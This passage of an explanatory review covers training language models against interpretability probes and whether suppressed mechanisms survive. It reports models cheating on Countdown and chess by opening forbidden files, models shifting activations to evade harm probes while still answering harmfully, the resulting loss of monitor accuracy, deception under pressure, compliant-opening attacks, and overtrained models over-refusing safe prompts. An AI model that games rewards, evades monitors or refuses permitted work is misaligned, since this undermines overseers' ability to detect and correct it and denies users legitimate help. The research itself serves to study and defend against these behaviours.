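Penalties on internal structure can also remove an ability that the model fails to rebuild. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps of pretraining, some of its attention heads abruptly specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link from a verb to its object. Soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the second change depends on the first, the researchers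 penalised the attention itself:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two.

With this penalty in place throughout, the specialised attention did not form and the model never acquired the grammatical ability. Its loss still dropped suddenly at around 6,000 steps, earlier than usual, which the researchers attribute to a competing strategy that the specialised attention normally crowds out. That strategy helped the model predict words for a while but did not replace the grammatical ability, and the final model was worse.

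In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) also penalised the attention that lets a model copy earlier sequences, and found the same pattern in two-layer versions of GPT-2. The copying heads almost disappeared, and the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later words. Aoyama and Wilcox caution that other abilities that normally emerge at the same stage may have survived, because they suppressed only the structures they knew how to measure.

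The contrast with the bird classifier probably has two causes. A penalty on the largest attention weight between two words still applies if a different head starts attending between them, whereas a penalty on one fixed direction doesn't cover other directions. The bird classifier also started from a pretrained encoder that already represented the background, so it only had to pass on that information in a new direction, while BERT would have had to learn grammar from scratch by a different method.

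The timing of the penalty also mattered. When the researchers suppressed the specialised grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps, BERT was better than normal at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the alternative strategy was emerging. When suppression lasted beyond that point, the grammatical attention still failed to form long after the penalty was gone.

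## What happens when training penalises a detector's score instead?

Suppose developers want to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. They can train a probe to detect harmful content in the model's activations while it is writing, and penalise the probe's score. A contribution penalty on harmfulness would be the wrong tool, because the model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and the penalty would weaken the link between recognising and refusing.

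Fel and colleagues call penalising a detector's score "expression shaping", as opposed to "reliance shaping". A feature's contribution depends only on the model's own computation, whereas a score penalty depends on how strongly the concept is present, however the model uses it. Developers can therefore keep the detector outside the model they are training and score the activations of another model that reads the same text.

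### Two ways to lower a score

For a model that generates text, the penalty is an average over the texts it writes:

cost = mean( Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(*q*ₜ) )

Here *q*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, ρ turns the score into a cost that is never negative, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later tokens less weight. The model's weights influence this cost in two ways, because they determine which texts the model writes and also which activations the probe reads. The gradient therefore has two terms:

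text term = mean( *C* × ∇ log π(text) )

activation term = mean( Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(*q*ₜ) ∇*q*ₜ )

*C* is the total cost of one text, and π(text) is the probability that the model writes it. The text term makes texts with a high *C* less likely. The activation term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully half of the time. If the probe gives the harmful answer a score of 2 and the safe answer a score of 0, the average penalty is 1. Training can reduce the penalty to 0.1 by making harmful answers rarer (5% instead of 50%), or by lowering the harmful answer's score to 0.2 while the model keeps writing it as often as before. The text term pushes only towards rarer harmful answers, and the activation term only towards lower scores.

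When developers penalise a probe's score, they can detach it with a stop-gradient or leave it attached. A detached score works like any other reward in reinforcement learning, and no gradient flows from it through the activations. If the score is attached, gradients flow through the probe into the layers below. Detaching the score doesn't freeze the activations, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, and an update that discourages one text can shift the activations for others. A stricter option is to have a frozen copy of the original model read the text and supply the score, so that the model in training cannot lower its penalty by changing its own activations.

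### Gradients through the probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, kept the score attached and used no other signal to make their models safer. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the direction that produces refusals. At each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, a probe scored every token of the answers at layer 19, and the loss was

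loss = mean( max(0, 1 + *q*) ) + β × KL

A positive *q* means the probe classifies the token as harmful, and a token adds nothing to the penalty once its score is below −1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's.

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted together until both lay on the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still separable, so a new probe could have told them apart.

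Libon and colleagues then updated the probe after every step by training it further on the current model's representations of the same 1,500 labelled answers. A joint shift no longer helps, because the boundary moves too. The probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees over the run, and harmfulness fell substantially while benchmark scores stayed close to the original. Discarding the probe at every step and fitting a new one worked about as well. Requiring each token to satisfy 16 nonlinear probes reduced harm further than using a single linear probe.

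The selected models refused explicitly in at most 1% of cases. Instead, they moved the request to a harmless topic (a tutorial on making a bomb became a recipe for a "bomb" dish), pretended to comply without giving usable content, or produced broken text, particularly in Mistral's case. Any text with low scores satisfies the loss, so the loss does not favour a clear refusal over gibberish. The training also made the models resistant to one common attack, removing the refusal direction. This changed their harm scores by at most 0.07, but raised the standard Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

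The method worked more cleanly for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, with a penalty on the scores of dishonesty probes at 16 layers. They tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with sets of linear probes, and its answers stayed coherent. In the published examples, the original model already gave the true answer when asked plainly, so training may mostly have needed to make an existing behaviour more robust.

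### Cheating at Countdown

Fel and colleagues tested both attached and detached scores on a task where cheating can increase the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 9B on a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model reads numbers from a file and has to combine them into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives only an interval containing the target and forbids the model to read a second file that holds the exact value. The reward is 1 for solving the puzzle on the first attempt, 0.9 for solving it on the second, and 0 for failing.

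The target is always the lowest number in the interval, though this isn't stated in the prompt. A model can therefore earn the full reward by opening the forbidden file, which the researchers call peeking, or by discovering the pattern, which they count as honest. Using the pattern is arguably a shortcut too, but no instruction forbids it.

They subtracted a penalty from each attempt's reward:

*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

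To get *s*, they took the highest probe score in the attempt and expressed it in standard deviations from the average of a group of 32 attempts. They reduced λ when the rewards within a group were nearly equal, and set it to zero when the rewards were identical. The penalty therefore has no effect on a group in which every attempt peeks and earns the full reward, so it has to work before cheating takes over.

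Under ordinary training, peeking rose from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Discarding every attempt that peeked prevented cheating in only one of three runs. All the probe penalties suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96 to 98% of puzzles honestly.

The effect carried over to a chess task the models had never trained on, in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model peeked in 30% of 512 puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The penalised models peeked in at most 0.4%. Those penalised on their own activations solved 48 to 60% honestly, and those scored by a separate frozen model solved 71%. This is encouraging, but the two tasks are similar because both tempt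 the model with a named file that the prompt puts off limits.

Whether gradients flowed through the probe made little difference to behaviour but a large difference to the monitor. Fel and colleagues passed held-out attempts by the original model through each trained model and applied the original probe. Before training, the probe distinguished forbidden from permitted file access with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. After 150 updates with gradients through the score, this fell to 0.57, close to guessing. It was between 0.87 and 0.90 when the score was detached or supplied by the frozen model. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every case. Part of the fall to 0.57 may come from an outdated threshold, but the best-fitting direction had also moved. The refitted probe's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the original after training with gradients, compared with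 0.65 to 0.75 in the other models.

### Harmful answers, with the score as the whole reward

Countdown has a task reward that still favours solving the puzzle. For their second experiment, Fel and colleagues took the models and data that Libon and colleagues had used and trained with the detector's score as the only reward, plus a KL term. Their detector was a difference of means between harmful and safe answers at layer 19, and they detached it. Each token received as its cost the harm that followed it,

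*G*ₜ = Σₖ γᵏ *q*ₜ₊ₖ

so the training discouraged words that led to harmful text soon afterwards. How soon depends on γ, since the sum reaches about 1/(1 − γ) tokens ahead. Horizons of 1 to 10 tokens gave typical harm scores of 0.02 to 0.07, while a horizon of 100 tokens gave 0.09 to 0.19, because it spreads the blame over the whole opening of the answer.

The table compares this reward, computed on a frozen copy of the original model, with Libon and colleagues' method, in which gradients flow through a continuously updated probe. A "compliant opening" means that the researchers started the model's answer with words that accept the request. The safe prompts only sound dangerous, and the researchers had not used these particular prompts to choose between checkpoints.

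| Model and training | Harm score | Harm score after a compliant opening | Safe prompts answered | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
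| Llama 3 8B, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and kept the original probe working, but it made the models refuse more often. Fel and colleagues report that the models refused 14 to 20% of safe prompts, measured on the same set they used to select checkpoints. Mistral left a third of the new prompts in the table unanswered, up from 9% before training. Libon and colleagues' method can reach similarly low harm scores, between 0.05 and 0.07 after 50 updates, but those models answered only 36 to 52% of the safe prompts.

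Fel and colleagues had more chances to find a good setting for their own method, the reward. They varied its strength, the number of answers per prompt and the horizon, but for Libon and colleagues' method they varied only the strength of the loss. They ran each setting only once. Still, the reward met their requirements over a wide range of strengths, so its advantage on harm does not seem to come from one lucky setting.

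The finding about the monitor has better support, because two further experiments isolate the cause. The first used the same probe as a reward instead of sending gradients through it. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, close to the 0.87 of a model trained without a harm penalty. The second started from a loss computed on a frozen copy, which influences the model only through its word probabilities. Adding a loss with gradients through the original probe lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

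A model can still exploit the score through the text it writes, even when the copy that reads the text is frozen. Fel and colleagues continued the reward training for 400 updates in Mistral and 1,000 in Llama. Answers to harmful prompts became long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts, respectively. Neither the harm score, which stayed at 0.01, nor the original probe's AUROC, still about 0.85, showed these problems. Long training with gradients through the probe also degraded the text. It inflated the activations until many tokens exceeded the size limit above which the researchers excluded them from the loss, so a low loss was partly due to leaving out tokens that mattered.

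### Why monitoring can survive when the monitor fails

Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes preserves monitoring, while Fel and colleagues conclude that it ruins the monitor. Both are right, because they tested different probes. Libon and colleagues fitted a new linear probe to each trained model and reported the result at the best layer. After training against a single probe, the AUROC was 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.89 before, and 0.98 for Qwen3 on dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. Fel and colleagues applied the probe from before training and obtained 0.52 for Llama. When they refitted it after 50 updates, they got 0.84 to 0.86 in the two models, which agrees with Libon and colleagues.

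A company that trains a model this way therefore has to refit its monitor on labelled examples that resemble what the trained model writes. It can reuse old texts by passing them through the new model, but they may not cover new kinds of misbehaviour. Libon and colleagues' new harmfulness probes worked well on other collections of harmful and benign text, with AUROCs of 0.91 or more. Their new dishonesty probes, fitted on lies that a prompt had requested, reached only about 0.7 on MASK, where models lie under pressure. The original model's probe did no better there (0.73), so this weakness predates the training.

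A successful refit also doesn't show that the training worked. In Libon and colleagues' runs with a frozen probe, the models kept giving harmful answers, yet a new probe detected harmfulness as well as in the successful runs.

Monitoring a different layer with an old probe would not have helped either. The loss in Fel and colleagues' experiment acted at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes through all the blocks below. With the frozen-copy reward, the original probes in Llama stayed within 0.03 of the unpenalised model's at every layer, while those in Mistral's final layers lost more accuracy. Old probes can also lose accuracy without a penalty, as the one for OLMo 3 did during ordinary reinforcement learning.

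### Should developers train on internals at all?

Many people in AI safety think that developers should not do any of this. The best-known statement of that view is *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on any technique for analysing that process. Developers use such techniques to find out that a model is misbehaving, and if they train on one, "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". He expects them to quickly lose the ability to see what is going on, in just the cases where they most need it.

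Experiments that passed gradients through a probe support the core of this argument. The detector that supplied the training signal became much less reliable within 50 to 150 updates. When the probe was frozen, the loss reached zero but the behaviour persisted. The broader prediction had less support, because a new linear probe recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

But that defence relies on labels. Harmful text and forbidden file access are easy to label, so a developer can always refit the probe. Interpretability would be most valuable for properties that cannot be seen in the outputs, such as whether a model is following instructions only because it suspects a test. Nobody has reliable labels for those, and a developer who spoiled the only detector for them might be unable to build another.

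Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models but describes an arrangement that avoids the most obvious failure. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to the content of beliefs. In his account, the reward updates desires, which the brain stores and updates separately from beliefs, so it creates no gradient that directly distorts the beliefs it depends on.

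Byrnes points out that a language model has no such partition, and a detached score reproduces it only partly. The reward sends no gradient through the probe, but it still updates the weights that produce the activations. In the harmlessness runs, this partial separation was enough to keep the original probe's AUROC within a few hundredths of its old value. Byrnes's later caveat also applies here. If a model happens to deceive in a way that the detector misses, the reward reinforces that behaviour, even though the reward would not have created it. The moralising monologues are a harmless, similar case, since training found texts that scored well and kept producing more of them.

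How often training finds such texts probably depends on whether the model has an easy, legitimate way to earn the reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the dispute, contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for writing harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so it could earn the reward only by evading the probe. According to the review, about 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the activations had changed even though no gradient passed through the probe. In the other, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes as rewards to reduce hallucination, and their probes still worked on the trained model. That model could easily admit that it did not know instead of evading the probes.

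The newer results fit this pattern. In Countdown, the honest solution was a simple rule about the interval, and a model can always refuse a harmful prompt or change the subject. A harder test would penalise cheating on tasks where the model can rarely succeed honestly, but Fel and colleagues' experiments don't include one.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the case for using interpretability to control what a model learns. It describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers choose data, train, evaluate and try again, and every example teaches more than they intended. For instance, a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate teaches both arithmetic and pirate talk. If interpretability tools can break down what an example would change inside the model, developers could keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk. The essay adds that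 the method must not fight gradient descent. It argues that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn what the data teach.

It also answers Mowshowitz directly. In the hallucination work, a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward. This held up over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The harmlessness runs partly support this answer, since the old probe kept working there too, but the model became much less useful. A developer therefore also needs some limit on how far the text can drift, such as a stronger KL term or a cap on length, neither of which is an interpretability tool.

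Frequent refitting is a separate worry. In the small ReLU network, refreshing a deleted direction every few steps eventually produced a nonlinear code that linear probes could not read. The language models showed little of this. Libon and colleagues found that new linear probes still worked after 50 updates with a refit at each one, although some later layers became harder to read when they fitted the probe from scratch every time. These runs are tiny compared with the training of a commercial model, so they can't rule out the same change happening more slowly.

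Developers still need a way to check a model after using its internals as a training signal. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, whereas a test before release can use slower tools that take more, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The July review similarly concludes that developers must keep in reserve some measures that are uncorrelated with the training signal. It argues that this is easier for probes than for chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If a model moves its planning out of the written reasoning, no monitor of that text can find it, whereas developers can reserve probes from other layers and other data.

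Fel and colleagues' results weaken that last suggestion when training passes gradients through a probe, because the old probes at most other layers failed along with the one at layer 19. Goodfire concedes that tools which share assumptions about how models represent concepts may miss the same things. Both sets of harmlessness experiments measured the remaining monitorability with more probes, fitted to the same kind of labels, so they have not tested the separation that the proposal depends on.

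## Which interventions and stress tests show whether the old mechanism is still there?

A causal test changes something (an activation, a block of weights, the input or the training data) and compares the model's answers before and after. This can show what the answers depend on, which a probe can't do because it only reads activations. The mildest causal tests show whether the model uses a feature on the inputs tested. More demanding ones try to bring the old behaviour back, which can expose a mechanism that another part of the model is suppressing. Any of these tests can miss a mechanism that is still there or seem to find one that is gone, so each needs its own control.

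### Removing or restoring the feature

Suppose developers trained the résumé screener with a penalty on gender, but women still score higher than men on some new résumés. If removing the gender direction from the activations closes the gap, the screener was probably using gender along that direction.

The result of an intervention depends a lot on what replaces the feature. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses the activation from a matched prompt with a different correct answer instead of zero, which the model may never produce.

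Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Take two résumés that differ only in gender. Let *a* be the activation along the gender direction for the résumé under test, *a*′ the activation for its partner, and *m* their midpoint. Replacing *a* with a value *v* amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two résumés, and −1 gives the résumé its partner's value. If the woman's value is 6 and the man's is 4, setting both to zero gives the woman a dose of −5 and the man a dose of +5. Her activation moves far past his old value, and his moves further from her old value. Setting both to 5 would remove only the difference.

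The gap can also close because the intervention generally disrupted the model. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested for this in Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They split the model's computation into features with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the feed-forward blocks, and grouped the features by concept. To redirect the answer to another state's capital, they reversed the Texas features and amplified the other state's. They then repeated this with random features, matched in number and layer. The table shows how often the old answer disappeared and how often the intended one appeared, at the default settings.

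| Questions about | Old answer gone, labelled features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer appears, labelled features | New answer appears, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four subjects, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled ones did. The interventions were strong (a factor of −2 for the old features and 20 for the new ones), so some of this is probably due to general damage to the model. A developer who ablated "gender" features and saw an unwanted answer vanish could have got the same result with random features. The labelled features did better only at producing a specific new answer. After a search for the best strength and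 combination, they did so for 72.8% of the pairs of states, against 0.7% for random features. The equivalent test for the screener is to give Anna's résumé the gender coordinate of Ben's and check that her score moves to his, while changes of the same size in random directions leave it unchanged.

The reverse test, restoring a feature, can also mislead. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for features that five small open models need in order to refuse harmful requests. Switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance. Suppressing such features indirectly, through the features that inhibit them, flipped 29% of refusals, compared with 5% for random features from the same layers. But on prompts that had already got past the refusal, restoring one feature to its earlier value rarely brought the refusal back. Swain and Dutta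 conclude that refusal is spread over several features. If restoring one feature has no effect, the mechanism may therefore still be there.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Removing a component can also have little effect even when the model normally relies on it. In the name task that Chhabra and colleagues used with GPT-2 small, three main attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name normally leads its rival by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

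Self-repair, in which one part of a model compensates for the loss of another, can hide a mechanism from the test meant to find it. Suppose a screener's score depends on gender through one route, and a second route contributes only when the first is missing. If developers remove the first route, the score gap between genders barely changes, and they wrongly conclude that the screener makes little use of gender.

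Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known set of components *S* and then measuring how much more each remaining component *u* matters:

growth(*u*) = effect of removing *u* once *S* is gone − effect of removing *u* while *S* is in place

This score identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups belong to this particular circuit. The paper also proves that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and the same lack of effect when removed. A contribution penalty would also miss a dormant backup until training had weakened the main route, because it measures contributions in the model as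 it currently is.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. In their account, the compensating components were already pushing against the signal, and removing the signal only ends that opposition. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as these judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. As the researchers varied the dose applied to these neurons, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line,

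contribution = *q* + *γ*λ

with *q* and *γ* fixed for that component. Suppose *q* = 1 and *γ* = −1.5. In the intact model (λ = 1) the component contributes −0.5 and works against the verdict. With the signal removed (λ = 0) it contributes +1, and with the signal inverted (λ = −1) it contributes +2.5. It seems to come to the rescue, although the rule it follows never changed. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91. Beyond the range of natural activations the response levelled off.

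A component that already opposes a signal should respond in proportion when the signal weakens slightly, while a dormant backup should not respond until the loss is large enough. Removing a feature by degrees can therefore distinguish the two accounts, whereas full removal can't. For the name-moving circuit, the evidence leans towards Ahmad and colleagues' account, in which later heads already oppose the signal. Seven of the ten later heads they could test responded in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

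Developers can avoid much of the problem by changing the applicant's gender in the résumé itself, because that alters every route at once, but wording, hobbies and other details may have to change too.

### Patching activations and swapping layers

Comparing the trained model with its original shows where training changed it. In activation patching between models, developers run the same résumé through both, copy the activations at one layer from one model into the other, and let the receiving model finish the calculation. Copying the activations of every token gives the same result as swapping all the blocks up to that layer: a hybrid with the encoder of one model and the readout of the other.

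Suppose the original screener scored women two points higher than men with the same experience, and the trained screener shows no gap. We can test two hybrids, one combining the trained encoder with the original readout and the other combining the original encoder with the trained readout. If the trained screener still encodes gender but no longer uses it, the first hybrid brings back the two-point gap and the second shows none. If training erased gender from the encoder and left the readout alone, only the second hybrid shows the gap. If gender moved to a new direction, both hybrids may show little or no gap, because each readout is matched to the direction its own encoder used for gender.

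An override that acts above the chosen layer gives the same two results as an unused feature. Developers can tell them apart by moving the boundary between the models upwards in steps, keeping more of the trained screener's lower blocks each time. If the screener has an override, the old computation still runs, so the hybrid keeps its gap until the boundary passes the part that cancels it. If the screener ignores gender, the gap disappears once the boundary passes the layers that used to read gender. Developers have to locate those layers in the original first.

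Hybrids can mislead because the two halves did not train together. If ordinary fine-tuning rotated a direction, the transfer may fail for reasons unrelated to the penalty, so the control is a hybrid made with a copy fine-tuned without the penalty. Copying individual components is even riskier, because the same computation can move elsewhere in the model. Senthil Kumar trained models to reproduce their own outputs through fewer and fewer connections. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the strongest published search found in the unmodified model, on average by a factor of 8.1. Comparing the models connection by connection would show a large change, although they still did what they had done before.

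The layer swap by Fel and colleagues is the closest researchers have come to running this test on a contribution penalty. Moving five blocks from the penalised OLMo into the ordinary DPO model carried over as much as 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Every hybrid stayed within 0.6 points of the DPO model's average on six benchmarks, which rules out the swap having reduced sycophancy by breaking the model. Single blocks carried over far less, so testing blocks one at a time would have underestimated their joint effect.

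Swapping single blocks above the penalty had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stopped sycophancy by no longer reading the feature. It fits better with a change in what the lower blocks pass upwards. The upper blocks may respond to the sycophancy direction as before but receive less of it. The old probe still worked almost as well as before, but that does not rule this out, because its AUROC would stay the same if all the scores fell equally. A simpler possibility is that DPO raised sycophancy by altering those five blocks, in which case replacing them with any version that lacked the alteration would help. Swapping in the same blocks from the model before DPO would show whether the penalty added anything there.

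### Forcing the old behaviour back

If a model has stopped using a feature, turning the feature up should change nothing. Developers can add the concept direction to the trained model's activations, in amounts within the natural range, and compare the response with the original model's. Fel and colleagues ran their steering test for sycophancy on the pre-DPO version of OLMo. Running the same test on the penalised model, around the penalised layer, would show directly whether the upper blocks still respond to the feature.

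If a behaviour returns under a strong intervention, that is weak evidence that the old mechanism is still there, because the intervention itself can supply what was missing. This applies to Lee and colleagues' test on GPT-2 and Jang and colleagues' test on image classifiers. The control is to apply an equally strong intervention to a model that never had the behaviour.

In a harsher version of the test, researchers hold the suppressed feature down and search for any other change that brings the behaviour back. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, began with interventions that worked. In each, a set of SAE features stayed clamped at a fixed value, and the model stopped doing what it had done before. They then added a small vector *δ* to the clamped activation,

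*h*′ = *h*(clamped) + *δ*

and adjusted *δ* step by step until the old answer returned. To stop the search from simply undoing the clamp, they removed from each step the part that would have changed the clamped features. The clamp stayed on throughout.

On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the clamp had changed 91 correct answers to wrong ones. The search restored 90 of them without measurably moving the clamped features. In GPT-2's name task, it restored all 37 suppressed answers. In a third setting, the clamped features made a model refuse harmful requests, and the search stopped the refusal in 23 of 24 cases. However, the clamped features drifted a little, and only 15 of the 24 responses were close to the original answers.

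Cui and colleagues call a set of features a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour, and a complete bottleneck if no permitted change elsewhere can restore the behaviour while the set is held fixed. Their clamped features were handles but not bottlenecks. In the refusal experiment, the behaviour returned mostly through the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce and that the clamp leaves in place. Tiwari and colleagues had also found most of a probe's signal in the reconstruction error, so a penalty on SAE features may miss much of a concept.

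The recovery rates alone don't establish that the old mechanism survived, because the researchers optimised *δ* for each example towards an answer they already knew. With enough freedom, such a search might also produce answers the model would never have given. Recovery is stronger evidence when restoring the old behaviour takes a much smaller *δ* than producing an unrelated behaviour of similar difficulty. A failed search doesn't prove that the mechanism is gone either, because a different starting point or a larger search budget might have succeeded.

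### New inputs and adversarial prompts

Unlike the tests so far, changing the inputs requires no access to the model's internals. It shows whether the behaviour returns in situations that users might create. The inputs should differ from the training data in ways that matter for the mechanism. Karvonen and Marks found that bias disappeared on short test prompts when the model was instructed not to discriminate, but returned when they added realistic company details. Fel and colleagues made a smaller change when they tested on a chess task after training on Countdown, because the forbidden file looked much the same in both tasks.

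A model can behave well on new inputs for the wrong reason. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that gave false answers when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) included instructions to please the user or play a role. They count a false answer as deceptive if the model answers truthfully when asked neutrally. Training the models to give their neutral answer even with such prompts removed almost all of the deception. But the models had learned to behave as if the system prompt were not there, so they also stopped following its harmless instructions and stopped keeping secrets when instructed to. Neither the deception rate nor general benchmarks revealed this.

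Tang and Khanna avoided most of the damage by adding a sentence to the training answers in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it, and by including examples in which it obeys harmless instructions. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models used the system prompt about as well as before. For a penalty on sycophancy, the equivalent check is whether the model still responds to a user who is right.

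Adversarial prompts are a harder test because they are designed to bring out the behaviour. One simple kind is the compliant opening, which barely affected the models that Fel and colleagues had trained on a frozen copy's reward. It had a much larger effect on Mistral 7B after training with two methods that judged only text. After DPO on pairs of answers ranked by a judge model, the opening raised the harm score from 0.25 to 0.55. After a method that repeatedly imitates the least harmful of several answers, it raised the score from 0.27 to 0.74. Much of the improvement from these two methods therefore depended on how the answer began. These were single short runs, so they don't show that training on text must have this weakness.

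A model that withstands such prompts may still have the mechanism. In *Beyond Forgetting (2026)*, automated prompt search was likely to fail against models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, because the altered activations gave the search no useful signal, but attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy to near its original level. Prompts can also wrongly suggest that the mechanism remains. If a prompt supplies the forbidden information or orders the model to agree, the response shows that the model follows instructions, which it can do without the old mechanism.

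### Relearning

Relearning is the most demanding test because it allows the weights to change. Developers fine-tune the trained model on a small amount of data and measure how much of the old behaviour returns. The method draws heavily on research on unlearning, where researchers hoped to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights permanently.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave that hope a precise meaning. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer if nobody could tell from the weights afterwards which year had been the true one. To test this, they collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of historical events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They retrained it on four fifths of the facts, 628 of them,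 and asked about the remaining 157. Retraining could not have taught the model those, so any that came back had been there all along. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

on the facts left out. For knowledge from pretraining, every method they tried gave a rate of at least 88%, provided it had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. The methods had hidden the facts and not removed them.

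They also point out that relearning speed means little without a baseline, such as a model that never knew the facts. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment (2026)*, edited models reproduced a suppressed secret after one to three training steps on it, and the probe had read the secret perfectly throughout. But an unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold, so the step counts barely distinguish the models.

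Later studies have added rules that make the comparison fairer:

- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE (2026)* gives every model the same budget, 50 documents and five passes over them. It ranks methods at that budget and makes no claim about how robust any of them is in absolute terms.
- *Distance Is Not Enough (2026)* discards settings in which no model recovers anything, because they only show that the attack was too weak. With enough passes every method in the study gave the knowledge back, and attacks that included the forgotten examples were by far the strongest.
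- *Beyond Forgetting* separates relevant from irrelevant data. A small number of related examples restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated examples did not.

Some unlearning seems to last. *Unlearning That Lasts (2025)* retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Within one topic, retraining on ten questions brought back one of the ten others. The test follows the same logic as Deeb and Roger's, and the results are well below their 88%, though the models and facts differ.

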